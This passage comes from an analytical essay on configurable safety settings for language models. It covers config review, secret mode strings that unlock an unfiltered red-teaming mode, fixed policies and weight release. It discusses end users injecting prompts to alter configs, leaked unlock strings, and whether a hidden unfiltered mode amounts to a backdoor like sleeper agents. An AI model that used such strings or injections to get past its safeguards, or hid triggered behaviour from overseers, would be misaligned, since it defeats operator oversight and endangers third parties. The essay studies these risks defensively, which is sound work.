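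Their method, MORA, changes the prompts instead. A language model combines a harmful request with a harmless one, for example "How do I descale a kettle, and how do I get into my neighbour's wifi?" A good answer can be both safe and useful by explaining the descaling and declining the rest. MORA writes four versions of each combined request, samples eight answers to each, and discards versions whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. It then keeps the version with the largest reward gap between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, and uses those two answers for DPO.

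Replacing the purely harmful prompts with 5,856 of these examples gave the best overall result in a test of eight training and merging methods. These are three of them:

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| DPO on the pairs with the largest reward gap | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MORA | **96.5%** | **79.1%** |

MORA makes better training data, but it doesn't remove the limit on how safe and helpful a single answer to a dangerous request can be. Huang and colleagues describe it as breaking the ceiling on safety and helpfulness, but they measured harmlessness on harmful requests and helpfulness on a separate set of general ones. A model can score well on both by refusing the harmful requests and answering the general ones, without ever giving a fully safe and fully helpful answer to a dangerous request.

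The three explanations can all be true because they apply to different parts of the problem. A prompt's limits best explain why dangerous requests force a choice between safety and helpfulness. Mixed scorers and earlier training better explain why Tuan and colleagues' safety setting changed helpfulness even when no such choice was necessary.

### What should the model answer?

Chang and colleagues' measures assume that some answer can match the request exactly. With safety and helpfulness, that often isn't so.

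No barbecue menu fits `[helpful=1][harmless=0.2]`, because a harmful menu, such as one that makes guests ill, isn't helpful. The right answer is therefore an ordinary good menu at every safety setting. A model that always gave one would do no better than chance on the binary test for this prompt, so a safety control that works sensibly shouldn't get a perfect score on it.

Tuan and colleagues give "Can you tell me a joke?" as an example of a prompt for which it is hard even to define a balance between safety and helpfulness. A joke can be clean or crude, and funny or dull, in any combination. A crude joke may suit a comedy club but be useless to a primary school teacher, yet a reward model that scores only the prompt and the answer gives it the same helpfulness score in both cases. At a high safety setting, the model should tell the funniest clean joke it can. A low setting should allow a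 crude joke but not require one.

Another of their examples, "I want the net worth of the person", needs information that neither setting supplies. The model should ask who the person is, since sharing a published estimate of a celebrity's wealth is harmless, but revealing a private person's finances may not be.

The two settings conflict when both are at maximum and the request is dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives the example of a user who asks what battery, current and wiring are needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 supplied the calculations, but refused outright when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously. GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for vendors.

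OpenAI's evaluation graded helpfulness from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a full answer, with 3 for concrete alternatives. GPT-5's reply could reasonably earn a 3, but a 4 would require details that would make it unsafe. Helpfulness can still improve below that limit. In a controlled experiment, training for safe alternatives raised the average helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests by more than one point, while keeping the model about as safe as refusal training did.

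The training reward decides what a model does when it can't meet both targets. Tuan and colleagues subtract the squared distance from each target, while OpenAI multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores. These are the results for four invented answers to a dangerous request, with both targets at 1:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Squared-distance reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
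| Bare refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Safe alternative | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | **0.50** |
| Explanation with some risky details | 0.8 | 0.6 | **0.80** | 0.48 |

Both rules rate full instructions and a bare refusal as equally bad, though few operators who set safety to its maximum would agree. The squared distance also ranks the risky explanation above the safe alternative. The product ranks the safe alternative slightly higher, but the order would reverse if the risky explanation were a little more helpful.

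Treating safety as a minimum gives a sensible answer in all of these cases:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y\; h(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x,y) \ge s_{\min}$$

Here $h$ and $s$ are the helpfulness and safety scores, and $s_{\min}$ is the operator's setting. The model gives the most helpful answer that is safe enough. The barbecue menu stays the same at every setting it satisfies, the joke can become cruder but doesn't have to, and the dangerous request gets the best safe alternative. This leaves one adjustable setting instead of two. An operator can no longer request unhelpful answers, which few people want, but still needs a helpfulness score that doesn't reward caution for its own sake.

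## Who should be allowed to change the settings

Whoever can set a safety minimum can also set it too low. The case for offering customers an adjustable model rests on three premises:

1. Legitimate users need different limits.
2. One adjustable model costs less than a separate model for each set of limits.
3. The provider can keep permissive settings away from people who would misuse them.

The first two premises explain why such a model would be useful. If the third is false, the provider has built a permissive model that anyone can use.

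### Different limits for different users

Zhang and colleagues give examples of why users need different safety settings. Game developers write dialogue that would count as violent elsewhere. Managers who run harassment training have to recognize many forms of discriminatory language. Most Western countries let adults drink alcohol, while some other countries prohibit it. Any single policy will be too strict or too loose for some of these users.

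A config reflects only what the operator wants, but the model's outputs can harm other people. A manager who gets realistic insults for a training course can also send them to an employee. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that social norms conflict and that someone has to decide whose values take priority. Under their method, the operator and the provider who approves the config make that decision in practice.

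A fixed policy still imposes the provider's values on everyone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's published rules for its models, argues that many questions have no single morally correct answer, and that greater intelligence wouldn't determine which trade-offs a model should make. This is a good reason to let publishers choose different rules on some topics, such as alcohol in fiction, but not to let anyone choose different rules about biological weapons.

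### The cost of one model and of many

Suppose $N$ operators each need their own limits. Training a model costs $T$, training an adjustable one costs $T_a$, and reviewing and testing one set of limits costs $R$. The totals are

$$\text{separate models: } N(T+R) \qquad\qquad \text{one adjustable model: } T_a + NR$$

The saving is $NT - T_a$, which grows with the number of operators. Zhang and colleagues call retraining for each group of users prohibitively expensive. An adjustable model doesn't save any review work, though, because someone still has to check every set of limits.

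The formula also leaves out the harm that mistakes can cause. A separate children's model that has never learned an unfiltered mode can't switch to one by accident. A single adjustable model uses the same weights for the children's app and the red team, so one leaked string or server error could affect every customer. Separate models don't remove this risk entirely, since a server can still send a child's request to the wrong model.

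A provider could train one adjustable model for the ordinary range of limits and keep the unfiltered mode in a second model on a restricted server. Few customers need that mode, so the provider would still keep most of the savings from using one adjustable model.

### Config review

Zhang and colleagues propose that only authorized people, such as safety experts at the customer's company, should submit configs. The provider reviews each config, changes it if necessary and puts the approved version in the system prompt. The customer gets an interface with that config in place, and end users never have direct access to the adjustable model. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for individual professionals. The provider verifies each professional's credentials, relaxes refusals only in their field and keeps the adapted model on its own servers.

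Reviewing a config checks its rules but not how the model will answer under them. CoSAlign's Llama model gave helpful but forbidden answers to 8% of prompts under unseen configs, so a provider also has to test the model with each config it approves. The reviewer may also have to rely on the customer's own account of its business.

End users can also try to change the config through their messages (a form of prompt injection) or get the model to reveal it. Zhang and colleagues consider their models robust because the models did well on general safety tests. But those tests used an ordinary system prompt and direct harmful requests, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle attempts to change a config. The researchers expect that further training to prioritize system instructions over user messages would help.

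### Secret strings

Si and colleagues protect their unfiltered mode by keeping its string hidden from users. Their example strings each have eight lower-case letters or digits. There are 36⁸ such strings, or about 2.8 trillion, so a user is very unlikely to guess the right one if it is chosen at random.

A leak of the string that controls the settings is the greater danger. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but replacing the string requires more training, because the model learned what it means during training. Until that training is done, the server can delete the string from anything users send. A leaked config is less serious, because an attacker can use it to read the rules but not to change them.

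Secrecy also doesn't prevent misuse by people authorized to have the string. An employee with access to the unfiltered mode for red-teaming could use it for something else, and only a record of each use would reveal that.

### A fixed policy

PACT's fixed policy is meant to hold even when the operator is malicious or the reviewer careless. On requests that triggered the policy, Si and colleagues found that PACT's answers were safe 99.4% of the time in the test with randomly assigned actions, but only 83.3% of the time on CoSApien. If about 7% of CoSApien's prompts triggered the policy, as in the tests overall, the lower figure is based on about a dozen prompts and is very imprecise. Still, the policy is protected from operators only to the extent that training succeeded.

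The fixed policy also covers only the critical risks on its list. Suppose a betting site assigns "comply" to gambling, and its chatbot encourages a customer in debt to keep playing. That could do serious harm without involving any of those risks. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the fixed policy and the operator's policy is sometimes unclear. They want institutions to oversee any use of "comply" for risky content, and organizations to audit their custom policies, particularly in healthcare and education.

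### When anyone can download the model

All three safeguards are weaker when the developer publishes the weights:

| Safeguard | Main weakness on the provider's server | With published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Config review | The model may break an approved config | Nobody has to submit a config |
| Secret string | The string may leak | The unfiltered mode is in the download, and only secrecy protects it |
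| Fixed policy | It covers only listed risks, and makes some errors | It stays in the weights, but further training can weaken it |

Someone who downloads a model takes over the roles of provider, operator and user. Si and colleagues say they will release the PACT models. Anyone could then write an operator's policy, and no institution could provide the oversight that Si and colleagues recommend.

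The safest choice is to leave the most permissive behaviour out of the published model, as Si and colleagues did with TinyR1-Safety-8B.

Releasing one more permissive small model may make little difference, because permissive models are already easy to download. Qwen3-8B, the public model that both methods started from, already gave unsafe answers to 69% of the attack prompts in WildJailbreak. This argument becomes weaker as a model's abilities exceed those of the models already available.

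### The wrong string and no string

Si and colleagues tested what happens if the server sends a random string or leaves out the system prompt. They used the model trained on both American and Chinese policies, and scored it as before, with half marks for a refusal:

| Setting | HarmBench | English jailbreak prompts | English average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive string | **96.00** | **94.30** | **97.45** | **95.13** |
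| No system prompt | 89.83 | 87.40 | 93.97 | 91.51 |
| Random string | 84.83 | 83.35 | 90.83 | 88.27 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 60.33 | 69.05 | 78.29 | 73.66 |

A random string clearly didn't turn on the unfiltered mode, whose answers would have averaged about 32 on this scale in the English-only model. The lower scores also don't prove that answers became more dangerous. With a random string, the English average was 9.17 points short of full marks, which could mean that 9.2% of answers were risky and none were refusals, that 18.3% were refusals and none were risky, or anything in between.

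Much of the safety of the model's fallback mode must come from the new training, because the model scored well above Qwen3-8B even with a random string. Si and colleagues, however, say the model inherited this safe mode from Qwen3-8B.

The model did worse with a wrong string than with none on all nine test sets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The paper doesn't explain why this happened. The model may have learned that a string of this kind selects one of three modes. An unfamiliar string would then signal that a mode had been selected but not which one, and the model might sometimes choose the wrong one. An empty system prompt gives no such signal. Judging by the English-only model's scores in each mode, the drop from 97.45 to 90.83 would require the model to use the refusing mode on about 16% of prompts, or the unfiltered mode on about 10%.

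Another possibility is that meaningless text in the system prompt makes any model's answers slightly worse. Researchers could check by giving the same random strings to Qwen3-8B before training. If its score also fell, the three modes would probably not be the main cause.

A server should reject a request with an invalid string before the request reaches the model. The two tests cover a wrong guess and a missing prompt, but not a user who has learned the correct string and types it into a message.

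### Is the unfiltered mode a backdoor?

In computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way around a system's protections. A model that gives harmful answers when its input contains a secret string seems to fit this description.

Si and colleagues anticipate the objection and contrast their model with "sleeper agents", which other researchers trained to be helpful until a covert signal appeared, such as a particular year. That behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Si and colleagues say their own strings are explicit instructions for use in secure, auditable environments, and that they included the unfiltered mode deliberately, for red-teaming.

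Suppose two companies train identical models with the same three strings. One documents the unfiltered mode and logs every use, while the other tells nobody that it exists. Only the second company's model has a backdoor in the objectionable sense, because the company keeps the mode secret, and nobody could detect that difference by examining the weights. Whether the mode is defensible therefore depends on who knows about it, who can turn it on and who checks how they use it.

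Si and colleagues' position on governance is less clear than their reply suggests. They call the strings explicit and transparent, but also describe the control as "stealthy" and hide it from users. These descriptions are compatible if the company tells users that the modes exist and keeps only the strings secret. For the model to be auditable in practice, the server would also have to log the mode used for each request, and someone independent of the team that runs the server would have to read the log.

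The form of the control can make an audit easier or harder. An auditor can understand a rule like "no severed limbs" in a config, but would need a key to interpret a random string. PACT provides even more information because it outputs the risk category and the action it chose. However, Si and colleagues recommend obscuring this reasoning in public products because attackers could exploit it, so auditors would need access that users don't have.

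Hidden instructions are also common in ordinary products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out rules for its models' behaviour, explains that OpenAI may add system messages that the businesses using its models can't see. But in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI publicly promises not to use customization to override any principle above the lowest level of authority, except to comply with the law. It also promises to be open about significant changes to the model's behaviour. A company with secret mode strings could make similar promises without revealing the strings.

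### Self-generated data and new risks

Zhang and colleagues want only authorized people to use adjustable models directly, and Si and colleagues want oversight and audits for PACT. Tuan and colleagues see much less need for caution. They argue that their method raises no new ethical concerns because the training data come from the model itself, and that its limitations are virtually the same as the original model's.

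Tuan and colleagues are probably right that a model learns few new dangerous facts from its own answers. But the risk also depends on how easily people can get unsafe answers from it. Llama 2's chat model rarely gave helpful but unsafe answers, and the training was meant to make them available on request. The control token is readable text, so users might guess it, which is much less likely with a random string. A provider would have to control who can set the token.

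A better defence of letting users change the safety setting is that its effect was weak. With held-out scorers, a higher setting produced a safer answer in only about 62% of comparisons, so a low setting gave a user limited power to make answers less safe. This defence would no longer hold if the method improved.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let operators change

OpenAI gives each of its rules a level of authority. In the *Model Spec* of October 2025, "developer" means a business or programmer who builds on OpenAI's models, which corresponds to an operator here. These are some of the rules that bear on safety settings:

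| Default rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Don't help with illicit behaviour, praise violent extremism, encourage self-harm or produce hateful content about protected groups | Nobody |
| Don't produce erotica or extreme gore, except in suitable contexts such as science, news or art | OpenAI only |
| Don't gratuitously abuse individuals | An operator or user, by explicit instruction |
| Don't swear | An operator or user, even indirectly, for example by asking for a realistic pirate |

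Under these rules, a short, balding professor who asks for a roast should get one.

Under OpenAI's rules, Zhang and colleagues' game studio would get only part of what its config allows. It could have cursing, and probably blood and dead bodies, since the rule on gore covers only extreme gore and makes an exception for art. Slurs against protected groups would be a problem, because OpenAI allows hateful content only in critical, analytical or educational contexts, and operators can't change that. OpenAI also said it was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings, after many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode".

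OpenAI gives operators wide freedom to add restrictions, reasoning that operators who restrict users too much will lose business to competitors. Competition may discourage needless refusals, but it does little to protect third parties from harm by a permissive chatbot, so the rules that nobody can change have to protect them.

Some settings depend on the user's age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. In March 2026, OpenAI described these as safeguards on top of its fixed rules. In the potion example from the beginning, the provider would therefore control the setting for a teenager, whatever the teenager asked for.

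Anthropic's constitution for Claude discusses how the model should balance helpfulness to Anthropic itself, to operators and to end users. Anthropic sets fixed rules, which it calls "hard constraints", only for a few especially high-stakes behaviours. For example, Claude must never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Elsewhere, Anthropic mostly wants the model to understand the reasons for its values and use judgement, because rigid rules can work badly in situations that nobody foresaw.

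Anthropic acknowledges that fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, which helps an operator who needs to know in advance what a setting will allow. But models don't always follow explicit rules. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, so an operator with permission to change a setting still has to test whether the model follows it.
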